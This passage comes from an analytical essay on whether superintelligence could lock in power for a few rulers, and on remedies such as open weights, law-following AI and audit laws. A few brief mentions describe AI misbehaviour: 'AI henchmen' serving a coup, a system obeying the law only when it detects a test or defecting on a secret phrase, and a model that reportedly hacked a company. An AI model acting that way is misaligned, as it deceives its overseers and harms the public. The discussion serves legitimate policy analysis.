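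Superior knowledge is a poor answer to the "who" question. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that being an expert doesn't make someone the boss. A doctor may know far better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but can't order the patient to have it. The twelve would have a stronger argument in Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. People can judge whether it does from the authority's record, without understanding its reasoning.

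But people have to be able to check the record. In the test case, the twelve control the systems that produce the statistics, news and AI advisers people would use to check it. Rost tested a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six common requirements for good government and found that it seriously failed four. Better institutions might repair two of those failures by limiting the authority's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. Rost thinks the other two would require new political theory, because citizens could neither follow the authority's reasons nor effectively contest its power. The twelve are human and could explain themselves, but if they approved whatever their systems recommended, they might understand the reasons no better than anyone else.

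### The case for concentration

The best argument for letting the twelve keep their power is that dividing it might kill a great many people. In the earlier example of ten developers who might each release a dangerous system by mistake, the chance of at least one such accident was about 40%. With a single developer it would be 5%, or possibly less, because a developer without competitors has no reason to hurry. War between great powers would also be impossible if only one power were left.

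*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a more general reason. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and they could hardly have confiscated all the glass. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city this way, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

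Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

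Besides dangers from individuals, Bostrom describes weapons that would give an enormous advantage to whichever state struck first, and activities that do harm only because millions of people take part, as in a much worse form of global warming. Protecting against all of these dangers would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones whose recordings AI checks for signs of an attack. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

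The twelve could introduce all of this at once. A world of 200 governments might agree to it only after losing several cities, and if a single state refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, somebody could build the weapon there.

The twelve might also be good people. 80,000 Hours considers the argument that they may have taken power reluctantly, because others were racing to build unsafe AI, and that people who reach such a position tend to be unusually competent, but doesn't find it particularly compelling. Still, a benevolent group with superintelligent advice could end diseases and wars that elected governments have tolerated for centuries, and the people who would otherwise die from them have a strong interest in that happening.

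Bostrom's argument supports strong government more clearly than it supports government by twelve people whom nobody can remove. An elected world government could run the same inspections. Bostrom also warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. More limited measures could also deal with some of the dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

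An elected government would probably be less strict, though. Voters might reject the necklaces, or switch them off after twenty years without an attack, and an attack might come the next year. Anyone who wants to be able to remove rulers has to accept some of this risk.

Living under the twelve also differs from trying to bring them to power. The struggle for power is over in the test case, but today it would still lie ahead. 80,000 Hours warns that the prospect of total victory could make powerful people take greater risks to avoid losing. A policy of concentrating power for the sake of safety might therefore cause the war it was meant to prevent.

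### If nothing threatens the rulers

Four arguments against benevolent rule are that power corrupts, that ruthless people are more likely to obtain it, that rulers make their moral mistakes permanent, and that the world loses its variety. All four draw on experience of rulers who could lose power, whereas the twelve are secure.

Part of the argument that power corrupts is weaker for rulers who can never lose power. Dictators censor newspapers and torture dissidents partly to stay in power, and 80,000 Hours notes that such rulers would have no rational need to do either. They might still do it out of spite or fanaticism. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, partly for ideological reasons.

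Security also removes a reason to treat people well, because the twelve would face no consequences for breaking their promises. They would be more tempted to break promises that required larger sacrifices, so they may be more likely to keep people comfortable than to protect their liberty. Keeping everyone comfortable might take a tiny fraction of the twelve's wealth, so they could do it out of mild goodwill. Tolerating speech they found disgusting, or giving up a plan for the solar system because most people disliked it, would be a greater sacrifice.

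The twelve are also secure only against outsiders. Any of them might fear being cut off by the other eleven, and so have reason to spy, recruit allies and strike first. Rule by one person would end these rivalries, but it would also remove the last people who could say no to the ruler.

The argument about ruthless people doesn't depend on how the twelve behave once they are secure, because it concerns how they got there. Suppose that 1% of people are ruthless and that a ruthless person is 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize absolute power when the chance arises. The share of ruthless people among those who seize it is then

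(0.01 × 20)/(0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 17%.

If the twelve are independent draws from this pool, the chance that at least one is ruthless is 1 − 0.83¹², or about 89%. For twelve people chosen at random, it is about 11%. The figure of 20 is invented, and conspirators may screen one another, though perhaps for loyalty rather than kindness. One ruthless member could be enough if that member found a way to command the systems alone. The argument is much weaker if the twelve inherited their position from an emergency committee appointed by an elected parliament. A secure hold on power makes a bad selection worse in every case, because nobody could correct it later.

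The argument from moral error is stronger when rulers are secure. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the Victorians or the Romans had been able to make their moral blind spots permanent. AI systems could keep enforcing such mistakes long after the people who made them had died. Nozick made a related point about utopias, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. He asked readers to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and then to consider whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us.

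This argument assumes that open societies tend to correct their errors. Suppose that in each generation an open society has a 30% chance of correcting a mistaken view on some moral question, and a 10% chance of abandoning a correct one. In the long run it will be wrong

0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

of the time. On that question, permanent rule by the twelve would do better only if their chance of being right at the start was above 75%. If open societies abandoned correct views as often as they corrected mistakes, they would be wrong half the time, and the twelve would need only to beat a coin toss. The example also assumes that the twelve never change their minds. A secure group that cared about morality could spend centuries reflecting with superintelligent help, free from wars and election campaigns. It would still be reflecting on the experience of very few people, and no one could make it listen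 to the rest.

Many people value variety for its own sake, and it also helps people find out how to live. Nozick's utopia was a framework in which people could found, join and leave many kinds of community and so discover which suited them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups who deliberate together can make better decisions than individual experts. Rost notes, however, that nobody has shown that such groups would also make better decisions than a mind very unlike a human one.

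Secure rulers could allow a lot of variety, since no monastery, commune or opposition newspaper could threaten them. Everyday life under the twelve might be more varied than in some democracies, unless people grew cautious and conventional because they knew they were always on camera. But the communities would exist only with the rulers' permission, and the twelve would still make a single decision for everyone on matters such as what to do with the rest of the solar system. For choices that large, the loss of variety and the risk of permanent error are much the same problem.

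Consent would not solve the problem. Suppose every adult voted to give the twelve permanent power. Nozick might accept the result for those who voted, because his framework lets individuals give up many of their own rights when they join a community. But their grandchildren would live under the same rulers without having been asked, and could not leave. Most people affected by a permanent arrangement are born after it begins, which is a reason to object to lock-in even if the first generation is delighted with it.

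### What evidence could settle

If people knew more, they would stop disagreeing about how likely a black ball is, whether an elected government could guard against one, what sort of person would end up among the twelve, and whether moral views improve over time. They would still disagree about how bad it is to live under a kind ruler whom nobody can remove.

A rough calculation separates the facts from the values. Let s be the chance of a catastrophe if many people share power and c the chance if twelve people hold it, counting a cruel tyranny as a catastrophe. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and D the loss from permanent domination by kind rulers. Concentration is the better choice if

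(s − c) × L > D.

If s is 10% and c is 4%, this holds only if kind but permanent domination is less than 6% as bad as a catastrophe. Evidence could change the estimates of s and c, and if c turned out to be higher than s, nobody who made this calculation would choose the twelve.

No experiment could measure D. It is zero for someone who cares only that people have enough, so even a small gain in safety would justify the twelve's power. D is large for Pettit. Rawls would reject the calculation in ordinary times, because he thought basic liberties could be limited only for the sake of liberty. A real threat to civilisation might meet that condition, since a devastated world would have few liberties left.

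Even then, the emergency might not last. Bostrom points out that a period of vulnerability can end when somebody invents an affordable defence. People who had accepted the twelve for the sake of survival would then want their power back but have no way to take it.

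## Is today's concentration a guide to what superintelligence would bring?

The AI industry of 2026 has little in common with a world under twelve rulers whom nobody can remove. Its leading developers keep overtaking one another, and they obey letters from the Commerce Department. Whether today's industry is any guide to such a future depends on how many of the differences superintelligence would remove. The table compares the two on six features. Under the hypothesis, the holder of power could be a company, a state, a small group or an AI system.

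| Feature | Today | Under the hypothesis | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between leader and rivals | A few months, and no developer has much more than a tenth of the world's compute | A lead that no opponent can overcome | AI research speeds up greatly, and the leader keeps its methods and weights secret |
| Need for human cooperation | Companies, ministries and armies need people who can refuse | Machines do almost all the work, including policing and fighting | Machines become reliable without supervision, and institutions adopt them |
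| Subjection to law | Companies obey orders that hurt them | The holder can ignore the courts | The holder gains control of whoever enforces the law |
| Visibility to outsiders | Outsiders can test released models but not internal ones | Nobody outside notices the decisive progress in time | The leader keeps its best systems to itself for longer |
| Speed of change | Fast in AI research, slow in most institutions | Decades of progress within months | AI research sustains its own acceleration, and its results quickly become usable power |
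| Reversibility | Rivals, courts, voters and customers can undo a lead | Lock-in | All of these checks fail, and nothing replaces them |

If AI progress sped up, a lead of a few months would become a much larger advantage, so the same gap between the leading companies could stop protecting anyone. The closeness of OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore reassuring only while the pace of progress stays moderate or discoveries keep leaking to competitors.

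Every company and state so far has depended on human cooperation, though AI already lets fewer people do more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic still needs those engineers, and they can resign or talk to journalists. Better machines alone would not end this dependence, because generals and ministers would also have to install them and could refuse as long as their consent was needed.

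The law restrains companies better than it restrains heads of government, who already command the police. In the disputes of 2026, the executive branch imposed its decisions before any court had ruled on them. A president would therefore find it easier than a company's chief executive to escape legal control.

Outsiders' view of AI development would have to change least of all, because they already depend on what developers choose to disclose. *When AI builds itself*, for example, relies partly on internal figures that Anthropic had not released before.

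The speed of AI progress matters relative to how fast others can respond. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within days of its release, while the litigation over Anthropic's supply-chain designation has gone on for most of a year. If AI progress became ten times faster, executive orders might still be quick enough to work, but lawsuits, elections and new statutes probably would not. Faster progress would therefore shift power towards the executive even if no company escaped government control.

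Reversibility is the hardest to judge. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic way to restore it. People might remain alive and prosperous. Handing decisions to machines does not meet this definition as long as people can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement. They also argue that each step towards such an outcome needs its own argument, since evidence that AI can speed up research, for example, does not show that an army will obey it.

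Long chains of steps usually make an outcome unlikely. If each of the six changes had a 70% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all six would be

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%.

But very fast AI research might also widen the leader's effective lead and produce machines that could replace its staff. If those three changes had a single 70% chance of happening together, only four independent steps would remain, and the chance of all four would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. The 70% is invented, but people do disagree about how closely the changes are connected, and those who expect a break with the present tend to think one development would bring most of the others.

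### Present power as the real problem

Others see continuity between today's concentration of power and what superintelligence would bring. *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era* (Michelotti, 2025) describes how a few founders already make decisions that affect billions of people. Because their shares carry extra votes, Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have over half at Alphabet. Other shareholders cannot outvote them, and users have no vote. On this view, rule by a few unaccountable people is already a problem, and it has familiar causes and calls for familiar remedies such as competition law. Michelotti also expects this concentration to end, since colonial companies collapsed and the early giants of American industry did not keep their original form.

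Some critics add that talk of superintelligence distracts from this problem or serves the companies. It can attract investors, make products sound more powerful than they are, and support demands for looser rules to compete with China. In November 2026, when Meta's models trailed its competitors', the company's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, announced that superintelligence was arriving, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

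However, a claim can be true even if someone has a motive for making it. Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence, which does little to promote the technology, and opponents of the companies make similar predictions. People can hold both concerns. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects to power that AI companies already have, accusing them of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

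### AI as normal technology

The most detailed case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It argues that AI's effects will take decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. Calling AI "normal" does not imply that it is unimportant, since the essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

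They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Methods can improve very quickly while adoption stays slow. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The need for safety also slows development. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people.

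Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is broader than getting one's way against other people. They argue that people became powerful through better tools rather than better brains, and that highly capable AI is dangerous only if it acquires power. They would therefore limit AI's power by restricting what systems can access, monitoring them, and giving them important work only after they have done well at minor tasks. Researchers who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims instead.

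The essay argues that if AI is a normal technology, concentration of power, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than a machine takeover, because they result from people using AI for their own ends. It also warns that the remedies conflict, because keeping advanced AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence but would make ordinary concentration of power worse.

The essay leaves out military AI on the grounds that it needs separate analysis. This is a large omission here, because many ways of seizing a state depend on its army. The pace of adoption across the whole economy may also be the wrong measure. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt technology, which is slow. A group planning a coup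 would be partly an attacker and partly an adopter, since it could break into computers quickly but would have to wait for the army to buy robots.

That update, from May 2026, responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government powers. They reply that restrictions would gain only a few months, because rivals, especially states, can match the most capable models within that time. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. If they are right, a monopoly on advanced AI would be very hard to keep. But they underrate chips as a bottleneck. A rival may know how to build a model but lack the chips to run it, and the most advanced chips depend on ASML's machines.

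In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) added an explicit condition to the theory, calling it correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes future effects look very different from past ones. Narayanan gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between a more capable model and its use.

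The condition makes the two positions easier to reconcile. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) thought it hard to find a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario. But somebody could accept their account of AI up to a discontinuity and Cotra's account of what might follow. The remaining dispute is over how likely a discontinuity is, and whether the slow adoption of technology would still protect people after one.

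### What a break would remove

People who expect superintelligence to break from today's pattern think today's checks on power depend on powerful people needing other people's labour and on no one being far stronger than all their rivals. Superintelligence could end both conditions. Michelotti is right that power has never been permanent, but past rulers depended on other people, so their fall is poor evidence about how long a ruler who didn't would last.

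The same reasoning limits the case that superintelligence would break with the past. Nobody has ever ruled without human help, so there is no record of such rulers lasting. They might quarrel, lose control of their machines or become incompetent. The argument shows that the old reasons to expect their fall would be weaker, but it doesn't show that they would rule forever.

Today's concentration would still matter if superintelligence broke with current trends. Whoever had the best model and the most chips when AI research sped up sharply would have a head start, and a government that already controlled its AI companies would be well placed to use them. Today's concentration may therefore be quite a good guide to who could gain extreme power, but a bad guide to how much power they would have. A developer with a tenth of the world's compute cannot dominate the world today, but we can't infer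 from that what it could do with a superintelligence.

### The evidence of 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof by working with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

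Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, compared the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process could enrich it further. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Only a week before the proof, forecasters had expected one in 2035, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If informed outsiders can be wrong by nine years about a public mathematical problem, they could easily misjudge a secret AI project.

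Understanding AI also considers the opposite interpretation, that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

The proof does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that AI's effects would be slow even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast. Everyday use of AI largely fits their account. Thompson, their critic, agreed in the spring of 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, remarks to a meeting of historians in November, leevinsel (2026) finds people's adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

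Their more specific expectations look less secure. They thought that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, and that the volume of AI research might be making it harder for new ideas to break through. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting lead over the best teams would refute this, but matching them would not. The prediction about persuasion matters more for power, because a ruler who could use AI to persuade people not to defend themselves would have less need for robot soldiers.

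The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around a new model, but a developer can set the same model to work on AI research as soon as it finishes training. An August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, listed in their *At a glance*, gives early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is compatible with this, because people were still directing the work.

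Progress in 2026 has therefore brought the speed of change somewhat closer to what the hypothesis assumes. It has had much less effect on the need for human cooperation or on whether companies obey the law. We would expect this combination if Narayanan and Kapoor were right, but also in the early months of a break.

### Three precedents

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter. In the mid-eighteenth century its army won control of Bengal, and the company went on to tax and govern much of India. Parliament started to regulate the company in 1773, when the company needed a government loan, and put its political decisions under a government board in 1784. In 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's Indian soldiers, the Crown took over its territories.

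A state can therefore take control of even a company with a large army. But this took 85 years, and Parliament had strong leverage throughout because the company needed its charter renewed and relied on British naval power. The company also relied on soldiers who could mutiny. A company with an obedient superintelligence might not need a charter, loans or soldiers. The people of India gained no share of the power the state took from the company, and the British Crown ruled them for another 89 years.

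Standard Oil is a closer match for today's AI companies, because it had a dominant business and no army. It refined about 90% of American oil by around 1880. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, the federal government sued the company in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Michelotti notes that its founder, John D. Rockefeller, kept significant holdings in the successor companies. The decision therefore divided the business much more than it reduced his wealth.

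The comparison with Standard Oil fails if an AI company's product can help it resist the state. Oil made Standard Oil rich enough to hire good lawyers, but it could not plan a legal defence, break into government computers or find new oilfields at an ever-increasing rate. The courts were also slow, breaking up the company 21 years after Congress passed the Sherman Act. OpenAI has existed for only about half that long.

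From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not conquer the Soviet Union or destroy the Soviet bomb programme, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that Moscow rejected. Optimists can take this as evidence that a state with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it.

The United States probably did not have such an advantage, though. It had at most a few dozen bombs in 1947 and faced a very large Soviet army in Europe. The bombs could have destroyed cities but could not have occupied or governed a country, and few Americans wanted another war. A superintelligence might provide the soldiers and administrators that nuclear weapons could not. It could also help design its successor. Having a bomb did little to speed up work on the next one, and Soviet spies helped end the American monopoly within four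 years. American restraint may have been due as much to these limits as to principle, and one case under one president is not enough to show how much each mattered.

The quickest of these three checks came from a rival state, while Parliament and the courts took decades. If AI shortened the time available to months, rivals might be the only check fast enough to work, and only if they were close behind.

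### What 272 experts thought

Because there is no close precedent, the remaining evidence is expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

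The study covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy.

Power centralisation, the study's term for power concentration, came fourth in average severity, with 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means very little. Participants put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18% (95% interval about 12% to 25%) if governments and companies continued their existing practices, and at 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose the three risks that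 concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The study's 18% covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits, so it should not be read as the probability of extreme power concentration. The $100 billion figure is less than a seventh of what the five hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026. Both a monopoly that overcharged its customers and a permanent world dictatorship could meet the definition. Someone who believed in continuity and someone who expected a break might therefore give the same answer while imagining very different futures.

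The participants may also be unusually worried. Some volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. About four-fifths came from Europe or North America. Power centralisation was among the risks they disagreed about more, because they had no record of similar events to guide them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such probabilities altogether for that reason. They are right that nobody should treat the 18% like an insurer's estimate of car accidents, which rests on many past cases.

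The study records what informed people believed after reading one another's reasons. Specialists from many countries rated the concentration of power about as highly as weapons and cyberattacks, so the worry extends beyond a few theorists of superintelligence. They gave their final answers before the advances of 2026, which may have changed some minds. One participant called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk of all, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, a view Michelotti and Cotra could both agree with.

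## What could spread the power or its proceeds?

The heads of the leading AI companies say they don't want power to end up in a few hands. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned in August 2026 of a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said much the same a few weeks earlier. They and their critics disagree about what to spread: the models, the power to restrain their owners, control of the project that builds them, or the money the models earn.

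### Open-weight models

In July 2026 Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal that everyone should have superintelligence (*The AI Future Is for Everyone*, 2026). Meta's longer August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose. But if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford a better lawyer. Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to hacking, because people with equally good systems could find and fix their own security flaws. He also argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, so safety has to come from many systems that check one another.

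Releasing a model's weights is the most thorough way to spread capability, because the developer can't later raise the price or cut anyone off. It would also weaken any plan that relied on a monopoly of the best systems. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised an open letter supporting open-weight models, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The letter argued that relying on a few closed models creates a few points where everything can fail at once.

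Meta's record is mixed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said that the company had to be careful about what it released, citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Alongside Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark (Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*). The essay came days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

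Dario Amodei, in a post published by Anthropic, objects that nobody can withdraw a model's weights after their release, and that it is very hard to add safeguards to them or see how people use them. The example of the lawyers depends on defence keeping up with attack, which Amodei doubts would happen in biology. A model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. Zuckerberg replies that such attacks have been possible for decades but very rare, that governments should control the physical materials, and that Meta should change its strategy if harmful cases emerge. Waiting for harmful cases is a weak answer when the first one could be a pandemic.

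Zuckerberg also expects the police and the army to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more compute and sometimes better models. If so, safety depends partly on some having more compute than others, because whoever has the most chips still gets the most out of a model that everyone can download.

Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open-weight models. He thinks China would have to take part for the tests to be effective. American rules can't recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its release led the Trump administration to consider action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

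### Public compute and competition law

Governments could also fund shared compute for independent researchers. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a research commons with access to the best models and enough chips to work at the frontier. He cites a policy under which Anthropic could secretly make its product's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. Scientists with their own models and chips could check such behaviour without the developer's permission, and could advise governments that lack experts.

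New York has a small computing commons called Empire AI, a partnership of public and private institutions with $500 million for research computing, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). Anthropic spent that much on compute about every five days in the third quarter of 2026. Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. A commons the size of Empire AI would be more useful for inspecting the leading companies than for competing with them.

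Competition authorities can stop the number of developers from falling. A merger between firms with market shares a and b raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 2ab. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, their shares of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025 would give a rise of

2 × 28.4 × 19.4 ≈ 1,100.

Under American guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. If Amazon bought Anthropic, Anthropic would lose its independence from a major supplier, but the index wouldn't change because Amazon isn't one of the five companies. A company can also hire another's staff instead of buying it. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, the British competition regulator decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it.

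Competition law is much less useful against a company that pulls ahead through its own research. It generally allows firms to win by making a better product, and a court case can outlast several generations of models. It may even hinder safety, since rivals that agreed to slow down together could be accused of running a cartel.

### Selling whatever a company uses itself

To prevent secret leads, Cotra proposes that any company using a model internally must let anyone buy access to it. A developer then couldn't have its best system do AI research for months while everyone else worked with an older one. Competitors, auditors and government agencies could use the same system to look for flaws and defend themselves.

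The rule would spread the use of a model without releasing its weights, so the developer could still monitor customers and cut off criminals. But it would also need to regulate price and supply, because a developer could otherwise comply while charging a million dollars an hour or reserving nearly all its chips for its own researchers. Rivals could also distil the model, which would narrow the leader's advantage and intensify the race.

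Models such as Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to organisations that defend computer systems, pose a harder problem. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos internally without offering it to everyone, so it would have had to leave the model idle until the safeguards were finished. That delay would be expensive, but it might be desirable if the main danger is a developer whose internal systems improve faster than anyone outside can follow. Exempting dangerous models would defeat much of the rule's purpose, since the most powerful models are likely to be the most dangerous.

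### Systems that refuse illegal orders

Cotra also proposes making developers train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. This addresses the danger that AI systems will carry out a coup that soldiers and officials would have refused to join.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) contrasts law-following AI with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and not constrained by the law. If a president ordered soldiers to assassinate a rival, the soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. An AI henchman would have no fear of prison, and if it picked out the government's opponents for tax audits, it might leave no record of a decision to target them.

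Legal action against the government after it breaks the law would often fail, because officials have legal immunities and a president can pardon people. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Because laws now impose duties on persons, they suggest making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily any rights. Congress could then refuse to fund AI agents for policing, prosecution and surveillance unless the government proved, by a method Congress specified, that the agents would follow a core set of constitutional and criminal laws.

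Nobody can yet guarantee such behaviour. A system might obey the law only when it detects a test, or stop obeying it when someone enters a secret phrase. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also reports disagreements about what following the law means. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. A system could follow a statute's wording or its purpose, and the two can conflict. It could predict what a court would decide, but a ruler who had filled the courts with allies would then get favourable predictions. The president may also claim the authority to interpret the law for the whole executive branch. A law-following army would probably refuse to shoot the opposition, but it would do little against a leader who dismantled democracy through valid legislation.

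Anthropic has voluntarily adopted *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it tries to train into its models. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic itself. The company admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Zvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't specify who may change it. Lawfare published the objection that the real power lies with the corporation that builds and configures the model. A commitment that a company's leaders can rewrite restrains its customers much more than it restrains those leaders, which is why Cotra wants a third party to verify compliance.

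### Audits, reports and whistleblowers

Three American states have passed laws that give outsiders some information about frontier AI developers, while Congress has done little. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law also requires independent audits of whether companies comply.

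The New York law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new research centre with $55 million in donations and capital will test advanced systems and help officials review the companies' safety frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the frameworks must cover outside evaluation and the security of model weights.

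The rule that matters most for secret leads requires these developers to send New York a summary, every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Officials would learn about dangers that no public test could reveal. Three months may be too long, though, because in an intelligence explosion a developer's systems could improve enormously between summaries. The maximum fine for repeated violations is also small, at $3 million, which Anthropic took in as revenue every 48 minutes in the first half of 2026.

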